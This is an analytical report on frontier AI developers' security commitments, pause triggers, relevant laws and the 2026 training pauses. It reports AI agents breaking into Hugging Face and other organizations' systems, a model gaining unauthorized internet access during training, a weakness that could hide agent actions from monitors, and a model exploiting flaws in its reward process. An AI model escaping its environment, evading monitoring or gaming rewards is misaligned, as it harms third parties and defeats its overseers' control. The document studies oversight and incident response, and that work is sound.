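In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic has basically replaced hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable. He still prefers a company that openly withdraws a promise to one that quietly breaks it. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls that Anthropic employees never described the pledge as depending on other companies, and argues that the policy could have said so if it did.

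Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy positions, listed the change among several reasons to doubt the company's commitment to safety. Amodei responded with a list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence, such as delaying Mythos and aggressively filtering out biological questions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that they did. These decisions are good evidence of what Anthropic's current leaders are willing to give up, but people wanted a pledge partly in case the leaders, or the pressures on them, changed.

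### Google DeepMind, Meta and the comparison

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* ties security more directly to RAND's scale. It recommends roughly SL2 for the abilities Google considers dangerous in biology and hacking, and roughly SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. Google reviews a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of these thresholds. For advanced AI research abilities, it also reviews one before large-scale internal use. The first version, from May 2024, mentioned pausing development if a model reached a threshold before its security was ready, but allowed Google to take other precautions instead. Like Anthropic, Google has presented its higher security levels as recommendations for the whole industry.

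Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 stated more bluntly that the company would stop developing a model that uniquely enabled someone to carry out one of the catastrophes the framework listed, unless Meta could reduce the risk. Meanwhile, only a small number of experts would have access to the model, and Meta would protect it against theft as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Commercial practicability is a weak standard for securing a model too dangerous to keep developing. If a model made such a catastrophe significantly easier but was not essential to it, Meta would not release the model but could keep developing it.

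| Policy | Trigger | Security required | What stops | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | The model makes existing dangers significantly worse | OpenAI's own list of controls, with no RAND level | Release, until misuse safeguards are ready | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | The model creates a new kind of danger | Not yet specified | Development | As above |
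| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Automated AI research, plus either a clear lead or strong evidence that competitors have contained the risk | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or protection matching competitors' | Development and release, as needed | Chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a trust must also approve if the case depends heavily on competitors' risks |
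| Google DeepMind (2025) | The model reaches a listed capability level | About SL2 to SL4, as a recommendation | Mainly release, and some large-scale internal use | Google's internal safety and compliance councils |
| Meta (2025) | The model uniquely enables a listed catastrophe | Whatever is feasible and commercially practicable | Development | Senior managers |

In every row, the developer judges whether the trigger has occurred. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to a plain rule, because it specifies the result that stops development and doesn't depend on what competitors do.

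### Is an attack ever a trigger?

Almost all the triggers in these policies are what the previous section called value signals, signs that the model has become more dangerous. None of the policies appears to name a break-in, an attempted theft or an attacker's interest as a reason to halt development. By contrast, the wording of NIST's 2025 draft covers a rising risk of unauthorized access but may not cover an increase in the model's abilities. A developer would need both kinds of trigger.

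OpenAI's framework comes nearest to a pause trigger in two clauses. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are not working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether the safeguards are still sufficient. If a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, it can ask the Safety Advisory Group for an urgent review while the group's chair coordinates an immediate response with the company's leadership. Neither clause requires anyone to stop work during the review.

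The framework requires adequate security while OpenAI develops a model at the High level. If a hacker got into the systems that hold such a model, OpenAI could conclude that its security no longer meets the standard and that it has to stop. But somebody would have to reach that conclusion, and OpenAI's handling of the warnings in May and June 2026 shows how an organization can fail to do so. A rule that named a confirmed intrusion as a trigger would remove the need for that judgment when time is short.

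Anthropic's policy recommends SL4 for models that help develop new weapons, based on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime. Evidence that a foreign intelligence service had begun targeting the company could therefore raise the recommended level. However, the level is only a recommendation, and the evidence would not trigger a halt. Anthropic also promises to report noteworthy changes in its protections, but generally in its next Risk Report, which comes out every three to six months.

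#### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

The clearest event-based trigger appears in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It describes a system that monitors a model as it works for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

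This rule avoids much of what went wrong earlier that summer. It names who receives the alert, sets a deadline, and leads to a pause when people are unsure. In June, by contrast, responders traced the agents' scanning of the research network and advised that the test did not need to stop.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity, so up to an hour might pass before the activity stops. In an hour, someone copying a 2-terabyte file at a gigabit per second could move about 450 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the file. Stopping the activity within an hour may therefore be fast enough to prevent the theft of a whole set of weights at that speed or slower, but it is much too slow to prevent the theft of passwords or a page of research notes.

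How disruptive the rule is depends on how many false alarms the system raises. To use invented figures, if it raised 20 a week and the teams could clear 90 percent of them in time, they would have to pause something twice a week. That would be tolerable for a single test, but much less so for the company's largest training run. OpenAI's rule covers "the activity", which presumably allows the teams to stop only the affected work.

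OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the models it covers. In August, the monitoring applied to all RL training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and to every use of Astra with tools. The model that escaped in July had no such monitoring because the company had underestimated its abilities, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). So even this trigger depended on OpenAI judging the model's abilities correctly beforehand.

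OpenAI built the rule to catch its own models. A human intruder who used a model to explore the network might trigger it, but one who logged in with a stolen password and copied files without using a model probably would not. OpenAI's published requirements for that second case mention logs, 24-hour on-call staff and rapid response, but no deadline after which training must stop.

### Are the planned levels of security high enough?

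A model that could automate AI research would surely be a top-priority target for the most capable states, and only SL5 is meant to withstand their best efforts. Yet Anthropic and Google both suggest about SL4 for such a model. Anthropic also asks for a strong argument that users backed by top-tier states could not do catastrophic harm with stolen weights, and that argument is hard to make at SL4.

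One possible reply is that Anthropic would set the requirement according to the attackers outside any credible safety regime, so a lower level might be enough if the most capable states joined such a regime, but no such agreement exists. The other is that SL5 isn't available, so a company that promised it would in effect be promising to stop. People who think a model of this kind should not exist without SL5 would accept that conclusion, so they disagree with the companies more about pausing than about security.

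Critics also find the measures vague. OpenAI's requirements include access controls, encryption, outside audits and more than one person's approval for changes to critical systems. Several correspond to measures RAND lists at SL2 or SL3, but OpenAI names neither a RAND level nor the attackers it expects to keep out. An outsider could therefore confirm that every measure was in place and still not know whether the weights were safe from a criminal gang. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch objects that the sections on safeguards generally do not say how much assurance OpenAI needs, and that the framework therefore commits the company to little.

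Anthropic defends its lack of detail. It used to attach specific lists of controls to future levels of AI ability but found this too rigid. It now prefers to describe the argument a developer should be able to make and which attackers that argument must cover. This has an advantage, since a list written in 2024 could have missed how easy AI would make it to find software flaws. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may differ greatly in what they consider a good argument, and it suggests that third parties should eventually judge these arguments.

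Anthropic's public Frontier Safety Roadmap fills part of the gap with dated goals, and Anthropic grades its own progress on them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed one goal almost three months early by developing a way to find jailbreaks at least as well as the participants in its reward programme. But the goals are not binding, and missing a security goal would not by itself delay a model.

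### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to making security a legal condition. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. They must also assess and reduce the serious risks from developing it.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, spells out these duties in more detail. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. Each signatory must set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out, including insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. NIST's drafts lack such a goal, although the code lets each company choose its own. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights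 anyone can download, for much the same reason that NIST considers marginal risk.

Under the Code, signatories also agree to proceed with development, release or use only if they find the model's serious risks acceptable. If a break-in undermined that finding, a signatory could not honestly rely on it to continue. Signatories also agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving the model, including theft of its weights, to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of them. Such a breach therefore explicitly triggers a report, but it triggers a halt only if the company itself no longer finds the risks acceptable.

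Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and require them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. These powers suit a product on sale but are a poor fit for a model that an American company trains in the United States and uses only internally, even though that model could also be stolen.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework describing, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. The law doesn't require a specific level of security, and no official can use it to order a halt. But a developer must follow its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

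Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Theft of a model's weights, or unauthorized access to them, counts only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign government copied a model and kept quiet about it, the developer would not have to report the theft under this part of the definition, even though anyone applying a policy based on confidentiality would need to know about it.

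SB 53 also gives developers a reason to promise less, because it binds them to what they publish. A company that wrote a clear pause rule into its legal framework could face a penalty for breaking it. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a separate document for legal purposes. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices match SB 53 and the EU Code, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond legal requirements. Calvin complains that Anthropic's legal document is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy and contains nothing binding on internal deployment.

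New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill legislators first passed in 2025 would have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the state dropped that ban in the final negotiations. Even the ban would have covered only release, so a developer with poor security could have kept training.

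#### Proposals for a power to stop training

Some developers have asked for more than these laws contain. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's proposal for federal rules that would require developers to meet security requirements for their weights and report serious security incidents within 15 days, and would let the agency in charge block risky models. Mathur reports a later proposal from Amodei that would require developers to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks before they begin training. Regulators could then stop the training itself, a power that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act grants.

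Calvin argues that a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress would set a very high bar for the federal government to block a model, while overriding much of state law. Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than passing no bill.

OpenAI has proposed that the industry agree on common capability thresholds, and that each developer show it has sufficient safeguards before passing the next one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company thinks the first threshold should prioritize monitorability, meaning how reliably people can track what a model is doing. Common thresholds would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone, but because they are based on capability, a developer that suffered a break-in between two of them would need a separate rule requiring it to stop.

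## What happened when developers paused on security grounds in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, usually because one of their own models had accessed computers without permission. They did so even though the published safety policies do not appear to name a break-in as a reason to stop development.

### After the Hugging Face breach

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI learned that its own agents had carried out that month's break-in at Hugging Face. It had missed signs of similar activity since May. According to its August account, OpenAI then stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It restored a more restricted way of executing code fairly quickly and reviewed the remaining workloads one at a time. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed further changes. OpenAI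 has not published an end date for the halt, and there may not be a single one because the workloads resumed separately.

In response to the news, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests on July 23. It stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything.

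In August, while gathering records for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. The company had stopped its tests on the day it saw the first evidence, but by then the earliest incident was about six months old.

Anthropic's internal cyber tests resumed after a brief interruption. Outside partners' tests of its unreleased models stopped for "several weeks", Reuters reported on August 31, the day Anthropic announced that those tests had resumed. The pause in outside testing therefore lasted at most about five and a half weeks.

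Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also disclosed that the company had paused training of unreleased models in its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. RL environments are simulated settings in which a model tries tasks and earns rewards. During the pause, the company built a program to monitor for attempts to escape an environment. Most RL training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments still needed a manual review or a newer version of the program. Training outside the higher-risk environments apparently continued throughout.

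Until then Anthropic had given a different impression. On August 19, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic's own pause was narrower, covering only the riskier environments, whereas OpenAI had stopped RL training on its latest models. But anyone who read the August 19 statement would have assumed that Anthropic had not needed to stop any training.

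### The Astra pause

OpenAI's next halt followed a test of Astra, which was then unreleased. On the night of August 6, the company concluded from the result that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, announced stricter controls for OpenAI's more capable models, including isolated test environments, more monitoring, encryption and stronger protection of model weights. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet these controls and let the rest continue.

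OpenAI's policy requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level. OpenAI acted before it was sure its model had reached that level, which it confirmed only on September 1. If it had waited for confirmation, it would have spent more than three weeks developing the model under controls it had already judged too weak.

OpenAI had started slowing down before the test result. At a security conference earlier that week, OpenAI's Michael Dalton said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration that it planned to delay Astra's release. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work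 amid cyber concerns* (2026).

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had also stopped RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused aspects of AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI gave no start or end date, but if the pause had ended by the announcement, as its wording suggests, it began by August 4, before the Astra result. In that case the result can't have prompted the pause, although OpenAI cited both the result and the Hugging Face breach when explaining why it had slowed down.

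OpenAI paused its largest planned RL run for longer, while it used smaller-scale training and tests to check the model's behaviour and the company's safeguards. It resumed the run on August 28. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that the larger runs it held back were for future versions of the model. Holding them back therefore probably did little to delay Astra's first release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold at the start of September.

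Many other Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18 because they had not moved to better-protected systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, which was sensible because stopping that research too would have delayed the work needed to end the halt.

### September and after

On September 20, 23 days after OpenAI restarted the large run, a research model in training got limited internet access it was not supposed to have. A second model monitoring the training detected this, according to The Insider, a Russian news outlet. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reported. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that RL training and internal use of its frontier models resumed on October 1.

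The September halt was OpenAI's broadest of the year, covering nearly all internal work with its strongest models. Its summer halts had covered only particular kinds of work or particular runs. OpenAI also caught the September incident itself, though it hadn't caught the Hugging Face break-in until the damage was done. But it had spent the summer strengthening the places where it trains models, and a model still got out of one within weeks.

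According to another report by The Insider, news that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites came out shortly before the pause became public. In its later accounts, OpenAI gives only the September 20 incident as its reason for stopping.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, says the company used its strongest models for this, so the pause presumably had an exception for them. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI uses and mistakes in how it had set up its own services. OpenAI fixed these and restarted training without live internet access.

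The search also helped people outside OpenAI. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program, whose developers have since released a corrected version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

OpenAI reported that its agents had found no route to the internet that they "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had published the results of a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not checked the fixes.

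In the same period, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a planned successor to Astra. This delayed the release but did not stop the company from training models.

In the last known pause of 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model after its November decision on automated AI research. One of its reasons was to better protect its weights. This was the only time in 2026 that a developer publicly gave the risk of theft as a reason for postponing training.

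On August 5, Meta disclosed a similar incident, in which one of its recently released models had got into a third party's computer system. Axios reported two weeks later that every major AI lab had disclosed recent cyber incidents. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's determination to press on. There appears to be no public record of Meta, Google or SpaceXAI halting training. They may have stopped some work without announcing it, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did for weeks.

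### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't publish a figure. It released Astra on September 3, 27 days after announcing that the model might be at the Critical level. Those 27 days aren't the length of the delay, because OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand and would have needed some of the time for ordinary testing.

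The cost of idle computers gives a rough idea of the scale. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, for Astra's training run, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Suppose that a two-week pause left 100,000 of them idle and that each costs $2 an hour, an invented price. The bill would be

100,000 × 24 × 14 × $2 ≈ $67 million.

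An eleven-day pause would cost about $53 million. The true cost could be lower, because OpenAI could use the idle chips for other work. It could be much higher if the pause delayed a product that would have brought in more than $53 million a week.

The permanent safeguards may burden developers more than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed for the work it monitors. Over a year, that equals the computing needed to run the same work for another 73 days. OpenAI has also conceded that the safety documentation it now wants before training continues will slow its releases, IT之家 reports.

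Anthropic hasn't published what it lost through its summer halts, but it learned less about how dangerous its unreleased models were while it kept outside partners from running cyber tests on them. A developer that relies on such tests to decide how much security it needs can't go without them for long.

### Did an outside attacker trigger any of the pauses?

No developer has publicly given an attempt to steal or reach a model as its reason for any of these halts.

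| What stopped | Trigger | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | From about July 20; work resumed piece by piece |
| OpenAI: RL training on the latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face breach; OpenAI later cited Astra as well | Two weeks |
| Anthropic: cyber tests | Claude models had entered real organizations' systems | Internal tests briefly; external tests for several weeks |
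| Anthropic: higher-risk RL environments | The same incidents | Several weeks, longer for some |
| OpenAI: Astra work below the new security standard | Astra might have reached the Critical level | From August 7, with much of it still paused on August 18 |
| OpenAI: its largest planned RL run | The Hugging Face breach and the Astra result | Until August 28 |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model got internet access | 11 days |
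| Anthropic: training its next model | No incident; better protection of weights was one reason | At least six weeks |

In most of these cases, the danger came from a developer's own model, which got out during testing or training. Any victims were other organizations. OpenAI had described a possible reason in a July post about a new model designed to work on a task for a long time. OpenAI's earlier models gave up when they met a restriction, but the new one often kept trying.

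NIST's rule addresses the opposite problem of people getting in to reach the model. On a strict reading, neither the Hugging Face breach nor the September incident was evidence of "an increased risk of unauthorized access" to a model. A looser reading is more sensible because an intruder might exploit some of the weaknesses that let the agents out. On that reading, OpenAI was right to stop in July, both under NIST's rule and for its own reasons, but it should have stopped earlier.

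The Astra pause is closer to NIST's 2024 procedure. OpenAI found that the model might be more dangerous, raised its security requirements and stopped the work that did not meet them. It did not need any sign of an attacker to do this, and the 2025 wording may not cover a pause without one.

#### When outsiders did get in

Outsiders got into systems at both companies in 2026, during the Mythos Preview leak in April and Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI in July. Neither company is known to have paused any training in response.

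That may have been the right decision in both cases. No one is known to have reached the weights, and Hacktron was working under OpenAI's programme for reporting flaws. But the Mythos Preview leak is the clearest public example of the event NIST's rule addresses, and it led to a repair but no known halt.

In June, the US government issued an order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because of misuse, which led Anthropic to switch both models off. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that this disrupted Anthropic's customers. The order did not require Anthropic to stop developing either model. It is the only one of the year's halts that someone outside the company is known to have ordered.

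#### Anthropic's April changes

Anthropic came closest to acting on the threat of theft in early April, several months before it discovered that its models had broken into other organizations' systems. It had concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company put security ahead of other work, including research where necessary.

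Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left training work to help with safeguards. Product teams stopped developing most new features. The company reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic unless specifically allowed. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

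NIST asks a developer to "adjust or halt" development, and this was a large adjustment. Anthropic made it because it expected attackers, and has not said that it had detected any. Victims rarely detect a state's hackers, so Anthropic was probably right to act on that expectation.

### Would a developer stop for a suspected thief?

The pauses of 2026 are good evidence that a large developer can stop important work at short notice and restart it, but much weaker evidence that it would do so because it suspected theft.

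The evidence in the summer of 2026 was unusually clear. Hugging Face had announced a break-in, and OpenAI could trace it to its own agents. Anthropic could read, step by step, what Claude had done. A developer that suspects a spy may have only a strange login or a tip from an intelligence agency, and may not be free to explain publicly why it has stopped. If it decides not to pause, outsiders might never learn that it had a reason to.

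A developer also has different incentives to pause for a model's breakout than to prevent a theft. A model that breaks out of its training environment may be learning to cheat, which makes it a worse product. Anthropic had already stopped for similar problems. In February it discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model had begun to exploit flaws in how Anthropic rewarded it. In April it froze changes to its RL environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. These interruptions probably improved its models. Stopping to prevent a theft also protects a company's trade secrets, but most of the benefit goes to people whom a thief might have harmed, and they don't pay the company.

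Some of the repairs, such as fewer standing privileges and tighter limits on outgoing traffic, would make it harder both for a model to escape and for a thief to steal weights. OpenAI's agents also found ways to move between internal systems, which would be useful to a human intruder.

The published tests provide much less evidence about theft. OpenAI built one to see whether a model that couldn't solve a hacking challenge would attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried in 56 percent of cases, and Astra never did. This is encouraging about Astra's behaviour in that situation, but it doesn't show whether a foreign intelligence service could copy Astra's weights.

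OpenAI's *Path to Astra* lists two ways in which a model this good at hacking could cause severe harm: malicious people could use it, or it could take unauthorized actions itself. The safeguards it describes against malicious users are refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring. These safeguards work while OpenAI holds the only copy of the model's weights. On August 7, OpenAI promised stronger protection of the weights, but when it declared Astra safe enough to release, it published no evidence of how well that protection would prevent theft.

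## What should a pause cover, and what should end it?

NIST's draft advises halting training when the risk of unauthorized access rises, but a halt doesn't protect weights that already exist. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, during training so they can restart after a hardware failure. Each checkpoint is a working model that remains after training stops, so anyone who could have stolen it before the halt can still steal it.

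A halt by itself stops the model from becoming more dangerous, which limits the harm a theft could do, but it does little to change the chance of a theft. To lower that chance, the developer has to use the halt to restrict who and what can reach the weights. This is easier once training has stopped, because a model in training occupies thousands of connected chips, while a stopped one can be stored on an encrypted disk in a locked room.

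A model already on sale is harder to protect. Pausing work on its successor does not make the current model more secure, and the developer can't take it offline without ending the service.

The developer also needs to judge stored weights by what a thief could do with them after removing the safeguards. An early version of OpenAI's safety framework based protection against theft on the model's danger without safeguards, but based the decision to continue development on its danger with safeguards in place.

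### Responses, from mildest to most drastic

The right response depends on whether the signal concerns an attacker's interest, a way for an attacker to get in, the model's value to a thief, or a confirmed loss.

| Response | When it fits | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer people and machines with access | Interest, such as a surge in phishing | Theft by insiders or with stolen passwords | Flaws in the systems that still hold the weights |
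| Stronger isolation | Opportunity, such as a new flaw or a breached supplier | Break-ins from the internet or neighbouring systems | Insiders, and intruders who are already inside |
| Moving copies offline | Opportunity close to the weights, or a much stronger attacker than expected | Remote theft of those copies | Physical theft, and any copy the developer forgot |
| Delaying work that would make the model more dangerous | Value, such as a worrying test result | Growth in the harm from a theft | Theft of the model as it is |
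| Halting all work | Loss, or an intruder whose reach is unknown | Growth in harm, and everyday activity that can hide an intruder | Theft of stored weights |
| Deleting copies | Spare copies at any time; the last copy only if the developer can't protect it | Any later theft of those copies | Copies already stolen, and theft of the techniques for making another |

The order is only a rough guide to how much the developer gives up. Deleting forty old checkpoints that nobody needs loses almost nothing and leaves forty fewer to guard, but deleting the only copy of a new model throws away everything the developer spent on training it.

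Deletion can also destroy evidence. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents break out of their limits. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies advise developers to preserve whatever model weights and training environments an investigation needs. A developer that suspects theft should therefore probably keep one offline copy of the affected model until investigators have finished, and delete other copies only after recording where they were and who had opened them.

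### A state group and a half-trained model

Suppose an intelligence agency credibly warns a developer that a state group is trying to steal a model that is halfway through training. The warning names a supplier the group has been studying, but nobody has found an intruder.

All the figures here are invented. The chance of theft is 5 percent a month while the group is trying. A theft would cause $4 billion of harm if it happened today, rising steadily to $10 billion if it happened at the end of training in three months. The developer can take every copy offline within a week, which would cut the chance of theft to 0.1 percent a month. It could instead move the training run to its better-protected site, which would take a month in all and cut the chance to 0.4 percent a month.

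| Choice | Chance of theft over four months | Expected harm | Result after four months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue as before | 18.5% | $1.42 billion | A finished model at the weaker site |
| Halt, but leave the weights where they are | 18.5% | $0.74 billion | A half-trained model at the weaker site |
| Halt and keep all copies offline | 1.6% | $0.07 billion | A half-trained model in storage |
| Take copies offline, move them, then continue | 2.5% | $0.14 billion | A finished model at the better site |

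If a developer doesn't move the weights, theft is exactly as likely whether it halts or continues development. Halting cuts expected harm by about half, but only because the model stops improving. Moving the weights and then continuing is much safer than halting without moving them, even though the developer ends up with a more dangerous model.

Staying halted with everything offline would reduce expected harm by about a further $70 million. The developer would have to weigh that reduction against the value of finishing the model, and also count the risk of holding the finished model afterwards. At 0.4 percent a month, that risk comes to about $470 million of expected harm over the following year.

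The warning might be wrong. At the price used earlier, $2 an hour for each of 100,000 chips, a month of idleness costs $144 million. If the warning is right, moving reduces expected harm by about $1.28 billion. The move is therefore worthwhile if the warning has more than about an 11 percent chance of being right, even if it achieves nothing in the case of a false alarm. (This counts harm to the public as though the company had to pay for it, which it mostly wouldn't.)

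A more secure site may not exist. A developer that built its security to stop criminals can't reach SL4 in a month, and nobody has demonstrated SL5. The developer may have to choose between keeping the model offline for a year or more and accepting a risk it had ruled out.

The group may also already be inside the developer's systems. If so, the developer could copy the intruder's software to the new site along with its own. To avoid this, it should set up the new machines from clean software and issue new passwords, which would probably take longer than a month.

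### Who decides, and how quickly?

Suspending a password or disconnecting a storage system is easy to undo, so the security staff on duty should be able to do either without asking anyone. A named senior person whom they can reach at any hour should decide whether to halt a major training run. Deleting the last copy of a model should require several people to agree, partly because an attacker or an angry employee might want to destroy it.

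In the worked case, each day the copies stay online adds about $7 million of expected harm, while an idle day costs $4.8 million. It is reasonable to spend a day checking the warning, but not to wait for the next monthly meeting.

A theft in progress leaves much less time. OpenAI's published stopping times are for models that misbehave, but they give some idea of how quickly a large developer can act. If OpenAI's staff have not dismissed one of its most serious alerts within 30 minutes, they should pause the work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* announced a system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

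Before that system existed, deciding to stop a run and shutting it down could take far longer than detecting a problem. When a model in training got onto the internet on September 20, OpenAI's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today. But nobody stopped the run until about two and a half hours later, when it was shut down by hand. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". In two and a half hours, a thief copying at a gigabit per second could take about 1.1 terabytes, more than half of a 2-terabyte set of weights.

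The 35 seconds start only after a person decides to stop the work or a monitoring program triggers the stop. Stopping that quickly would have helped little with the confusion in September without clearer rules about when to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not disclosed independent test results for the system or how often the company has used it.

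Stopping a model's output also doesn't stop a person from copying files. To interrupt a theft, the developer has to cut the network connection or the thief's access just as fast, and OpenAI does not appear to have published how long that would take.

### Conditions for resuming

A developer should take longer to decide to resume than to stop, because a mistaken restart can expose the model again, while a mistaken halt loses some days of work. The developer can decide in advance what it will need to see before resuming.

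The simplest condition for ending a pause is a fixed list of controls. The October practices advise developers to confirm, before restarting agents, that monitoring, logging, limits on outgoing traffic and shutdown mechanisms all work. Anyone can check such a list, and it's hard to dispute that a control is missing. But the list covers only the weaknesses that somebody thought of. In July, OpenAI blocked the escape routes it knew about before resuming its hacking tests, and its agents found another route the next day.

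Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, thinks OpenAI's nonprofit parent must answer for decisions including how quickly to restart after "partial remediation". It says state attorneys general obtained commitments from OpenAI about this kind of decision.

A security test can find weaknesses that are missing from the list, provided the testers resemble the expected attacker. But it takes many failed attacks to show that a system is secure. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts will all fail about 35 percent of the time. The developer needs 29 failures in a row to rule out a 10 percent chance with the usual 95 percent confidence, and 299 to rule out a 1 percent chance. A human team can't mount 299 serious attacks, but AI agents might be able to. That is a good argument for the kind of testing OpenAI did before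 it restarted training in October, although hundreds of copies of one model will tend to miss the same weaknesses.

The results also need a judge who isn't responsible for the release date. OpenAI's September guidelines partly meet this need. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese report on the guidelines, describes a "dissent report" in which another employee looks for flaws in the training team's safety argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The team has to respond. The argument then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

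A single veto is a much stronger check than the advisory group in OpenAI's 2025 framework, because the others can't outvote one worried person. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, and a head of research has an obvious stake in the schedule. The guidelines also give auditors and internal oversight bodies, such as the board's safety committee, access to the argument.

No outside body sets a binding standard for these reviews. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute acknowledged that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices for managing them. The institute wants to help write better practices but does not seek to make them mandatory. The October practices from the US agencies recommend independent auditors too, but leave the decision to resume with the developer's senior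 leadership.

#### Safety cases
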